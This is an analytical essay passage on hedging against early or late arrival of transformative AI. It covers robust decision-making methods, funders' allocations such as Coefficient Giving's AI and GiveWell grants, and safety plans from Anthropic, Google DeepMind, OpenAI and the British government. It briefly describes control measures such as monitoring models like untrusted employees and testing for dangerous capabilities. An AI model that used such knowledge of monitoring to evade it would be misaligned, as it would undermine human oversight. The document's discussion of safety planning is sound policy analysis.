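The main plan is the best of the three in one future and fails in the others. The hedges lower its score by 10 points in its best future and by 5 in the late one, but they make its results acceptable in two other futures.

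This result depends on where the board set the line. If it had required 60, each portfolio would have passed in only one future and the hedges would have gained nothing. Like a cap on regret, the line needs a justification that doesn't depend on which portfolio somebody already prefers. A good justification would be that a score below 50 means the foundation's work makes no practical difference.

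### Plans that change course

The hedged plan still fails if AI arrives after 2045, but in that future the foundation has about twenty years to notice. It could decide now that if AI companies still employ people to do most of their research in January 2032, it will move the emergency team's funding and part of the main programme into field-building. If this changes the hedged plan's scores to 55, 70, 50 and 50, the plan passes in all four futures. The two middle scores fall because AI might arrive between 2032 and 2045, after the foundation has moved the money.

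An adaptive plan consists of actions to take now, signposts to watch, and prepared changes to make if a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested such plans in 23,508 possible futures for the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the past five years. Whenever these fell below set values, the manager started the next project on a ranked list of measures such as conservation and desalination. The analysts found that the existing system became vulnerable in the lower part of the basin if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.

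RAND's planners find good signposts by listing the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were wrong, then asking which of them could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. One such assumption in the foundation's main plan is that American companies stay ahead. The foundation can try to keep them ahead, watch for signs that they are falling behind, or prepare for that to happen, as the $5 million for contacts in China does.

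AI regulation mostly lacks explicit triggers for changing its rules. Kolt and colleagues examined four prominent frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, and found that each has procedures for making changes but none specifies what information should prompt them. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. They also warn that the case for strong intervention can weaken while evidence accumulates. For example, closing borders does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know the least about it. A trigger that requires conclusive evidence may therefore prompt action too late to be useful.

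*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making to governments that must choose which emergency capabilities to build. It proposes two criteria: value across many possible futures and low-cost protection against the most severe ones. It also proposes reviewing the choices whenever conditions pass signposts agreed in advance. The second criterion would allow a small hedge that helps in only one future, if that future is severe enough.

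### Counting futures and hidden probabilities

The hedged plan won the comparison by passing in three futures out of four, but that result depends on how the staff divided the futures. Suppose they split the period after 2045 into three futures, in which the United States leads, China leads or neither does, and every portfolio scores the same in all three as it did before the split. Field-building now wins, passing in four futures out of six to the hedged plan's three. The foundation's choice has changed even though it has learned nothing new about the world. Counting futures equally treats them as equally likely, so the split raised the implied chance of a late arrival from a quarter to a half.

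The foundation could instead weight the futures by probability. If the weights are 15%, 40%, 15% and 30%, the original hedged plan has a 70% chance of passing, compared with 45% for field-building and 40% for the main plan. But a foundation that trusts those probabilities can simply maximise expected value, and the hedged plan also has the highest expected value, at 56 compared with about 52 for each of the others.

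This is the first of two challenges that Mogensen and Thorstad raise. They focus on a version of the method that counts probability distributions rather than futures. A plan that is best under one's favourite distribution may be disastrous under others that also fit the evidence, so it seems wise to choose a plan with acceptable expected results under as many of them as possible. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also uses a set of distributions but judges each plan only by the one under which it does worst, whereas Mogensen and Thorstad want the moderate ones to count as well.

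Saying that a plan does well under "more" distributions requires a way to measure how many there are, and such a measure looks like a probability over probabilities. Savage pointed out that anyone who assigns second-order probabilities ends up with ordinary ones. If the board gives equal weight to a distribution with a 10% chance of early arrival and another with a 50% chance, it is in effect using 30%, and might as well maximise expected value with that figure.

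Mogensen and Thorstad reply, drawing on decision theory, that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the distributions is correct. When evidence is vague, perhaps no single distribution is correct, and the whole set most accurately describes what a reasonable person should believe. They are not sure how many people this will persuade. Specialists in deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also does not help anyone who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen. A board that uses a table like the foundation's should therefore admit that the count contains rough probabilities, and check whether the winning plan changes when the staff divide or weight the futures differently.

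### Why settle for good enough?

The second challenge is that wanting robustness does not by itself explain why the standard should be "good enough". The foundation could instead choose the plan that is *best* under the largest number of distributions, a rule the operations researcher Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s.

Mogensen and Thorstad answer by treating each distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer the tax alone, so the combination wins. If the ballot instead offers two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split 30 to 30, and the tax wins even though most voters prefer either combination to it. Robust satisficing corresponds to approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, so supporters of one combination can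 vote for both. This matters for planning because staff can divide almost any plan into variants. Under Starr's rule, a foundation could reject emergency planning merely because three teams had submitted similar proposals for it.

The protection works only if the line for "good enough" is fixed. RAND's analysts often define good enough as low regret, partly because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. This has the same weakness as minimax regret, because adding a new proposal can change which of the old ones is chosen. If the foundation passes a portfolio wherever its regret is at most 20, the hedged plan passes in three futures and the others in two each. Now a crash programme is proposed that would score 100 if AI arrives before 2029, 110 if it arrives by 2045 with the United States ahead, and zero otherwise. Adding it would cut the hedged plan to one pass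 and leave the others with two. With a fixed line at a score of 50, the hedged plan would keep its three passes and win. Mogensen and Thorstad also prefer a fixed line because a catastrophe that nothing could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though the regret of every option would be zero.

A pass mark ignores a lot of information. A plan that scores 49 in some future and one that scores zero both fail there, though the second might have achieved nothing for the foundation against a disaster. As a partial remedy, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing to draw up a shortlist and choosing from it on other grounds. They also concede that even if approval voting is better than voting for a single favourite, it may not be the best method available. Other voting methods need no pass mark, and Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust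 satisficing.

### A procedure for institutions

Thorstad defends the methods differently in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, by separating what makes a decision right from how people should reach one. Even if the right decision is always the one with the highest expected value, it does not follow that people should try to calculate expected values. Parents who calculated the value of every kindness to their children, for example, would probably raise them worse. On this view, Robust Decision Making is a heuristic, a practical procedure that leaves out some information to reach good decisions with reasonable effort.

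Thorstad gives three reasons why robust decision making may do better than a full calculation. First, a probabilistic model good enough to match it could be enormously expensive. Second, reputable consultants often refuse to build such a model under deep uncertainty because they don't think they could make it reliable. Third, a complicated model fitted to little data can predict worse than a simple one. Robust decision making also suits organisations better than individuals, since organisations decide in groups, can pay for computing and face high stakes. London's planners drew on such methods when deciding how high to build the walls along the Thames for the next century. Walls too low would leave historic districts open to flooding, and walls too high would waste billions of pounds.

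Critics object that a related method, info-gap decision theory, is just maximin renamed, and Thorstad notes that one could say the same of Robust Decision Making and Starr's rule. He replies that most of what is new comes before the final choice, in guidance on how to build the model, search for options and decide when to stop. That fits the table above, where the most useful step was noticing that the hedged plan failed only in a future with plenty of warning.

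The defence depends on the procedure producing good decisions, and there is little direct evidence that it does. As Mogensen and Thorstad observe, the plans are too recent to have long-run results, and existing evaluations mostly study how people use and perceive the tools.

### RAND's review of AGI forecasting

RAND researchers have also given advice on AI timelines in this spirit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods for predicting when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Large language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text.

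Sarma and colleagues mainly advise using forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, not as dates to optimise around. They want government agencies to prepare for the early arrival of AGI the way military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001. Planners do this even if they think such an event unlikely, and they do not wait until everyone agrees on the odds. The comparison supports having a plan, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a rough judgement of probability.

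They then consider a common argument for planning around short timelines, that being unprepared costs more than preparing too soon. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the early spending will still have bought expertise and ways of testing AI. But premature rules also have costs, such as burdens on start-ups and on defensive uses of AI, and these are harder to see because nobody can count the inventions that never happened. Taken to extremes, the argument would justify almost any precaution. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend looking first for actions that are valuable in every scenario, and they sort policies by how far the right moment to act depends on timelines:

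| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Government expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of progress, international forums | Now, whatever one's timelines |
| Security and safety measures | When a model shows a dangerous capability, before its release; assume the shorter of the plausible timelines |
| Support for research, computing and talent | Continuously |
| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or wage effects appear, using programmes built in advance |

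The first row may be less robust than it looks. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of these preparations would not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. In the foundation's table they would then resemble the main plan, which scores 10 if AI arrives before 2029. The review also describes the difference between arrival in 2027 and 2030 as having limited operational consequence. That may be true for an agency deciding whether to take AGI seriously, but a project that needs three years is possibly vital if AGI arrives in 2030 and worthless if it arrives in 2027.

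Sarma and colleagues propose two concrete triggers for rethinking plans that assume long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. But they caution against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. When AI reaches a threshold, people argue about what it means. A foundation that had adopted the second trigger would have faced such an argument in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The trigger is defined by the share of research that AI automates, and METR's estimate was of how much faster progress had become.

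Their solution is to let a trigger start a review. This avoids a foolish automatic response, but it also lets the board delay its decision. The foundation can reasonably make stricter commitments than a government, since it only has to move its own money and could correct a mistake more easily.

### What a full analysis of AI strategy would need

Nobody appears to have published a full quantitative analysis of this kind for AI strategy, in which a model tests options against thousands of futures and the options are revised over several rounds. The RAND review contains no such simulations, and the British government's AI scenarios are a small set written by hand. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the techniques to AI governance researchers and proposes that they use them.

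The hardest part of applying this method to AI strategy is building the model. Robalino and Lempert could discard any simulated future that did not reproduce fifty years of economic history, but no comparable record exists of how grants, export controls or safety rules affect the arrival of transformative AI. Thousands of simulated futures could therefore share one mistaken assumption, such as that governments respond to warnings within a year, and a plan that did acceptably in 95% of them would look far safer than it was.

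A foundation can do a small version without a computer model. Its staff can combine three arrival periods, two leading countries, fast or slow progress afterwards, and a cooperative or hostile government. That makes 24 futures, few enough to mark each portfolio as a pass or a fail in every one. They can ask an outsider to repeat the marking, then look for what the failures have in common. For instance, if a portfolio fails in nearly all the futures with a hostile government, a hedge against early arrival will not help much, and the money would be better spent on work that needs no government support.

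## How funders have divided their money

Long before transformative AI looked close, philanthropists had to divide money among views they could not choose between. Under its policy of worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) put significant money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of funding only the one it thought best. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, and it can mix values with beliefs about facts and about how to reason. Karnofsky explained and defended the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016).

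### Why not back the best guess?

One of Karnofsky's examples compares malaria nets with corporate campaigns to keep hens out of cages. Nets saved a year of human life for about $100, and the campaigns spared more than 200 hens per dollar. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's should think the campaigns about 10,000 times as good, while someone who thinks hens do not suffer in a way that matters should think them worthless. The two causes are unlikely to be about equally good, so Karnofsky accepted that there is a case for backing the best guess, at least for a funder willing to risk achieving nothing.

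Karnofsky's first reply was that returns diminish. He guessed that in a field such as AI safety, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit when spent on an ordinary worldview, it achieves 5 when spent on the best one, and the whole budget achieves 10 there. Spreading the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14. With returns diminishing at this rate, spending everything on the best worldview achieves more than spreading the money equally only if that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

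This guess implies that returns grow faster than the logarithm of spending but slower than its square root. If that held at every level of spending, the hypothetical foundation from the earlier sections would put about $10 million of its $100 million into short timelines, which it thinks have a 15% chance.

Karnofsky also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever became rich would also fund the others' causes until returns fell sharply. The rich person would then achieve half as much for their own cause, but the others would be far better off than without the agreement. Another reason was option value, since a funder with experienced staff in many fields can move quickly if it changes its mind. Karnofsky did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident in one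 cause.

The arguments from diminishing returns and option value also apply to AI timelines, but the argument for a bargain between rival values does not. People who disagree about timelines may still want the same things, and they will eventually find out who was right.

### Fixed budgets and gains from trade

Sempere (2023) pointed out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that a funder that gives each worldview a fixed budget can do worse by the standards of all of them. Suppose a funder gives $10 million a year each to animal welfare and AI safety (invented numbers, with linear returns). In the first year, each $10 million achieves 20 units if spent on animals and 10 if spent on AI safety. In the second year, these figures are reversed. The fixed budgets achieve 30 units for each cause over the two years. Giving all $20 million to animals in the first year and all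 $20 million to AI safety in the second would achieve 40 for each.

The funder could let its worldviews trade with each other, but Sempere objected that the exchange rate would depend on who bargained harder. Sempere preferred to estimate how much progress in one cause is worth in terms of another, but conceded that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. A funder with fixed budgets for early and late AI would have the same problem whenever opportunities in one improved faster than in the other, but could solve it more easily because both budgets serve the same goal.

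Coefficient Giving now rests its case mainly on values. *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. It argues that these may have no common scale. Coefficient Giving therefore divides money largely by how credible it finds each worldview, though it admits that it has no precise formula, and it accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard. This argument answers the charge that it should calculate one total, but not Sempere's example, in which both causes gain from the trade and nobody has to compare them.

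Coefficient Giving has also changed how it sets priorities. It had historically tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes between them, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). With larger budgets in nearly every fund, he wanted to shift attention from such trade-offs to more ambitious goals. Many of its best grants had gone to organisations that hardly existed until its staff found a founder or helped build them. A funder looking for hedges has particular reason to help create organisations, because a scenario that few people take seriously attracts few applications.

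### Coefficient Giving's spending on AI

Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding was itself a kind of hedge when it began in 2015. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz has provided most of the organisation's money, recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the risks then felt speculative to most people and seemed far off. In 2019 the organisation gave $250,000 to a student side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project's first cohort had five fellows. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Berger chose this example to illustrate how early bets can compound, so it doesn't show how much a small hedge achieves on average.

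The sums are now much larger. Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, gave the figures in early September 2026 in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | over $150m so far |

In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, because some teams would focus on starting organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028.

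Oehlsen also describes how the organisation's AI teams divide their work by timeline. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The other AI teams are organised by theme and, in Oehlsen's words, "hedge across different possible timelines". Oehlsen is uncertain when transformative AI will arrive and thinks most of the organisation's work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

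That last claim is weaker than it may sound, because a grant can be worth making under long timelines and still be far from the best use of the money in that case. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a breakdown of its AI spending by timeline, or a budget for Zabel's team, so outsiders can't tell whether it spends 5% or 50% of the billion on work that is useful only if AI arrives soon.

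It is hard to tell from the individual grants how the money is divided between early and late arrival of AI. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, which will need time to hire. Redwood Research, an established AI safety laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before either of those two grants runs out, but both organisations can produce useful work from the first month. Coefficient Giving could make the division clearer by recording how much of each grant's value would remain if AI arrived within two years, and how much if it arrived after 2045. The two totals would be informative even though many grants help in both cases.

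### A hedge or a new best estimate?

Most of the increase seems to reflect changed forecasts rather than a hedge. Oehlsen's own timelines have shortened, and she writes that people who took short timelines seriously look increasingly correct. Berger wrote in March that those people's predictions had been much more accurate than his. A funder that raises its probability of early arrival should spend more on that scenario under the ordinary allocation rule, even with no extra allowance for being wrong.

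Oehlsen's other reason for spending faster is that she expects a wave of new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money that arrives in two years. This would be a good reason to expand even if transformative AI were twenty years away.

Zabel's team comes closer to a hedge, since it prepares for one scenario while the thematic teams cover a range. Whether it is one depends on the best estimate of Coefficient Giving's leaders. If they still think AI will probably take longer than a few years, Zabel's team is the hedge. If they now expect it within a few years, her team is preparing for the main case, and the hedge is any work by the thematic teams that takes longer to produce results. Oehlsen says only that AI may "potentially" arrive that soon, without giving a probability.

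### Ord's judgement and his critics

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says he thinks the world at large does too little to hedge against advanced AI arriving early, while the AI safety community may be doing too little in case it arrives late. His evidence about the community is that he sees many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. He suspects that it underrates projects that need five or more years to produce results. However, appeals are a poor measure of spending, because slow projects such as PhDs and new research fields can use a lot of money and people without anyone urgently calling for them.

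Readers of the essay disagreed with this judgement from two directions. One accepted a wide range of possible timelines but still thought most people should focus on short ones. This reader gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The reader also expected work designed for short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI came later, and more useful than work designed for long timelines would be if AI came early. If this is right, a portfolio that looks like a bet on early arrival also partly hedges against late arrival.

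Another reader denied that the community was hedging well against early arrival. In this reader's view, much research on problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) implicitly assumes there will be many years to act on the results. The reader had seen almost no reports on those problems that covered how to solve them on short timelines. Counting grants by topic would not reveal this. For example, a report on how to share the wealth from AI would not help on a short timeline if governments would need ten years to adopt its advice.

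Another argument is that a small community need not hedge at all. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* wished the effective altruism movement were big enough to hedge more. But the commenter thought it was reasonable for a movement with only a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to stake them on something very important that nobody else was working on effectively. This argument assumes that the returns to extra spending have not yet fallen much, and it is weaker now that one funder expects to spend over $1 billion on AI in a year.

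### Other funders of AI work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, divides its money by values and causes. It expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds. About half goes to a general track, and the rest is split equally among five smaller programmes: freedom, fairness, climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each has its own panel of recommenders. The fund says the last three are meant to support kinds of work that it has not usually supported.

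Some of this money may work as a hedge on timelines, even if that isn't its purpose. The fund hopes that enhancing human intelligence will help people keep pace with AI, but that work would be of little use if transformative AI arrived in 2028. A full funding round takes six to eight months, but applicants can first receive a "speculation grant", usually within a month of approval. A funder worried that transformative AI will arrive early needs a fast route like this, however it divides its budget.

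Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, says its investigations focus on how much a project reduces global catastrophic risks. Its Emerging Challenges Fund made six grants in 2025. Some of the money funded training for government work on AI, which takes years to have much effect, and some funded discussions on AI and arms control. Neither Longview nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to publish a breakdown of its grants by AI arrival date.

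The OpenAI Foundation may soon matter more than either. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names it and Coefficient Giving as likely to handle most of the money from the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the listings could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. The foundation does not seem to have explained how it weighs early against late arrival of advanced AI.

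A foundation whose wealth is in AI shares will probably have plenty of money if AI advances quickly, but its wealth may collapse if AI disappoints investors. Work that prepares for advanced AI arriving late could then lose its funding just as a late arrival became more likely. The foundation could protect this work by selling some shares now and committing the proceeds to it for many years.

### Funders outside AI

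Early transformative AI would also change the value of grants that have nothing to do with AI safety. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, argues that most funders of such grants have not adjusted their plans. Conrad funds work on alternatives to animal protein and puts the chance of transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation may replace science as the main obstacle, so a funder in this field should consider paying for more regulatory advocacy now.

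Conrad compares the situation to the 2024 US election. Global health and climate funders knew Donald Trump had roughly a 50% chance of winning, but most were unprepared when his administration dismantled the aid agency USAID and much of the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law.

Conrad suspects that some neglected grants would do 10 to 100 times as much good as a typical one if AI arrived soon. A grant that does 10 times as much good in that case, and none otherwise, has the same expected value as a typical grant if the probability of early arrival is 10%. At 25%, the bottom of Conrad's range for arrival within five years, it is worth 2.5 typical grants. Such grants are hard to find, and Conrad gives few examples. Conrad wrote the post quickly and was about 70% confident in its thesis.

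One reader asked why someone who had moved so far towards short timelines would not switch entirely to AI work. Conrad had been considering it, but replied that grantmakers know their own fields best and that AI safety funders might do better to hire experienced people from AI organisations. Conrad also conceded that preparing one's existing cause for AI might still be a form of denial. Another reader thought the argument was strongest in emphasising projects that remain valuable whether AI comes early or late, because grantmakers can choose these without predicting the date.

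Coefficient Giving had already made a small hedge of this kind. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice from June, describes Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on global health in an era of transformative AI. The call offers $10 million to $30 million for research, policy and field-building, with particular attention to poorer countries. It is not meant for developing new AI tools.

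### The timing of a $1 billion grant

A month later, Coefficient Giving made a far larger decision, also partly because of AI. It raised its 2026 commitment to the charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). For comparison, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts its total grants for 2025 at $418 million.

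The main reason was an expected increase in funding from Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) and other donors. A dollar does more good today if more donors will soon be competing for the same opportunities, and charities need time to grow before they can use larger sums. Faster AI progress was a secondary reason. If the world handles transformative AI safely, it could become so much richer that poor countries need less aid, so a fixed budget for global health should be spent sooner. Good Ventures also prefers to give faster.

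The grant hedges through its timing, by paying for vaccinations and bed nets, which would be good purchases in any year, before AI or new donors make the money less useful. In return, Coefficient Giving accepts a lower standard. It will now pay up to about $100 for a year of healthy life, twice as much as before, so the last dollar it spends does half as much good.

Suppose, for illustration, that a funder's last dollar does 1 unit of good if spent now. If saved, it would do 2 units if neither transformative AI nor a wave of donors came, and half a unit otherwise. Ignoring investment returns, spending it now is better when the chance that at least one of them comes is above two thirds. That threshold could be lower if early spending also helps charities grow.

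Coefficient Giving's leaders did not need to agree on timelines to make the decision, and Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the global health work, have different ones. They also disagree about whether the grant counts as worldview diversification. Berger sees a modest benefit in supporting safer, better-evidenced programmes alongside riskier ones, while Reid thinks the comparison of marginal returns already accounts for that benefit. The comparison favoured GiveWell, because Coefficient Giving's new funding bar was equivalent to about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale and GiveWell was still turning down grants below 6. The same money would therefore do more good at GiveWell.

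The expected donors may never appear. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) described the increase as a one-off surge. It said the forecast of new money depended on how much some extremely volatile assets will be worth, what share of that will go to philanthropy soon, and what share of the philanthropic money will go to global health. It considered the new funding as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. If it is zero, charities that expanded this year may have to shrink again. A funder can reduce the disruption by telling charities which part of a grant it expects to renew.

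## What AI companies and governments have set aside for less likely scenarios

AI companies and governments control things that a foundation's money cannot easily buy, such as the most capable models, large amounts of computing power and the authority to make law. Several have published plans for AI futures that may never happen. In the six cases below, only OpenAI stated how much it would set aside, and it reportedly never delivered that amount.

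| Case | Scenario covered | What the actor committed | Did it call the scenario unlikely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Making AI safe proves very hard or impossible | Research directions, and a plan to raise the alarm | No, it called a wide range of scenarios plausible |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Highly capable AI by 2030 | A research plan built on measures it could apply quickly | No, it called this plausible |
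| OpenAI, 2023 | Superintelligence within the decade | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then | Partly, as it said superintelligence seemed far off |
| British government, 2026 | Five AI futures for 2030 | A document, and help with using it | It gave no likelihoods |
| US Congress, 2025 | AI that approaches or reaches human level | A committee required by law, without its own staff or budget | No |
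| RAND, 2026 | Any path to such AI, including a dangerous race | Nothing, as this is a proposal to the government | No |

Almost none of these companies and governments said how likely they thought their scenario was, so an outsider can't tell which plans are hedges and which are preparations for the main case. Calling a scenario "plausible" gives little information, because the word could describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and these would justify very different amounts of spending.

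### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios that differ in how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In the optimistic case, existing training methods are largely good enough, and the main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in international power. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves and so should not build one.

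Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate case, where it expected safety research to make the most difference. For the pessimistic case, it planned to collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and then "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. If the problem turned out to be barely solvable, the plan might instead be to halt AI progress while everyone worked on safety.

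The hedge requires few extra resources, because the same tests are useful in all three cases. Methods for measuring a model's safety would confirm that systems are safe in the optimistic case, catch problems in the intermediate case, and provide evidence for raising an alarm in the pessimistic case.

It is less certain that the alarm would be raised in time. Anthropic acknowledged that signs of the pessimistic case may be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst scenarios might look like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gives the pessimistic case a 10% chance and its tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would expose the danger 60% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If dangerous systems look safe and the tests would expose only 10% of them, a clean result lowers it only to about 9%. Anthropic's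 stated rule is to act as if it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not, so a clean result from the second kind of test should hardly change its behaviour.

Critics also object that a company building frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, is already making a bet. Anthropic replies that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It accepts that research on such models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

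Two people can agree about how useful frontier research is and still disagree about whether Anthropic should do it, because they assign different probabilities to the same scenarios. Suppose, as an invented example, that working on frontier models does 30 units more good than working on smaller ones in the intermediate case, makes no difference in the optimistic case, and does extra harm in the pessimistic case by adding another competitor to the race. If the intermediate case has a 60% chance and the pessimistic case 10%, the expected gain from the intermediate case is 18 units, so frontier work is worthwhile unless the extra harm exceeds 180 units. If the chances are 50% and 20%, that limit falls to 75 units.

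The alarm is partly a hedge against Anthropic's main activity, since it could reduce the harm that frontier work does in the pessimistic case. For that to happen, the company would have to publicise evidence against its own products, and other people would have to act on it. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. It published the first version of such a policy that September and has revised it several times since. An alarm would probably give less warning now. If Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated in November, a sign that would have appeared two years before a dangerous model might now appear one year before it.

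### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. It considers short timelines plausible, meaning that AI will match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks before the end of this decade. It does not predict this, but considers it plausible partly because forecasts vary so much and have moved so far. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

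Shah and colleagues respond with an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that DeepMind could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. The measures fit the way companies already build AI, and include testing models for dangerous capabilities, limiting who can use the models, and monitoring them as a security team would monitor an untrusted employee. The paper leaves out more fundamental research, which could take many years but might make AI safer in the end. This omission reflects the paper's scope and does not show that DeepMind has stopped funding such work.

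The approach gives up some possible benefit in order to be ready early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that quick measures achieve 60 units of good whenever AI arrives, while a fundamental project achieves 100 if it has ten years and nothing if it has less. The fundamental project is the better use of a team only if the chance of having ten years is above 60%. A company that thinks the chance is 50% should put that team on quick measures, but if it has several teams, it can give one to the fundamental project as a hedge against late arrival.

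The plan allows for uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive, but much less for uncertainty about how companies will build it. Shah and colleagues assume that today's methods, based on learning and search with ever more computing power, will remain dominant. If progress within these methods stalls, they expect their plan to fail "relatively gracefully", because weaker AI would pose less danger. If a different method takes over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate. A different method is more likely if AI arrives late, because there will have been more time to invent one, so the plan protects better against early arrival than late arrival.

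Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also deliberately leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later, when researchers should know more about how such systems work. Waiting has option value, but the plan depends on AI not improving in sudden large jumps without a matching jump in computing power or research, and on safety research speeding up along with everything else. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research but made safety research only 50% faster, a problem that now looks three years away would arrive in a year and a half. By then, safety researchers would have done two and a quarter years' worth of work at today's pace, instead of three.

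### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to find out how to control AI much more capable than people, and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI said that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade. It pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had already secured on this work over the four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

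The pledge would have shrunk in importance even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 chips and its total then grows at that rate, the 20 chips are 5% of the total after one year and about 1% after two. A hedge against superintelligence arriving early should grow as the company's models become more capable, so a share of each year's computing power would have been better than a share of the 2023 stock.

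Outsiders also had no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Computing power that a safety team does not use has immediate commercial value elsewhere in the company. A pledge is easier to keep if the company publishes the amount delivered every quarter, or if the board must approve any reduction.

### Britain's five scenarios

In June 2026 Britain's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five futures. They differ in how capable AI is, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

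| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
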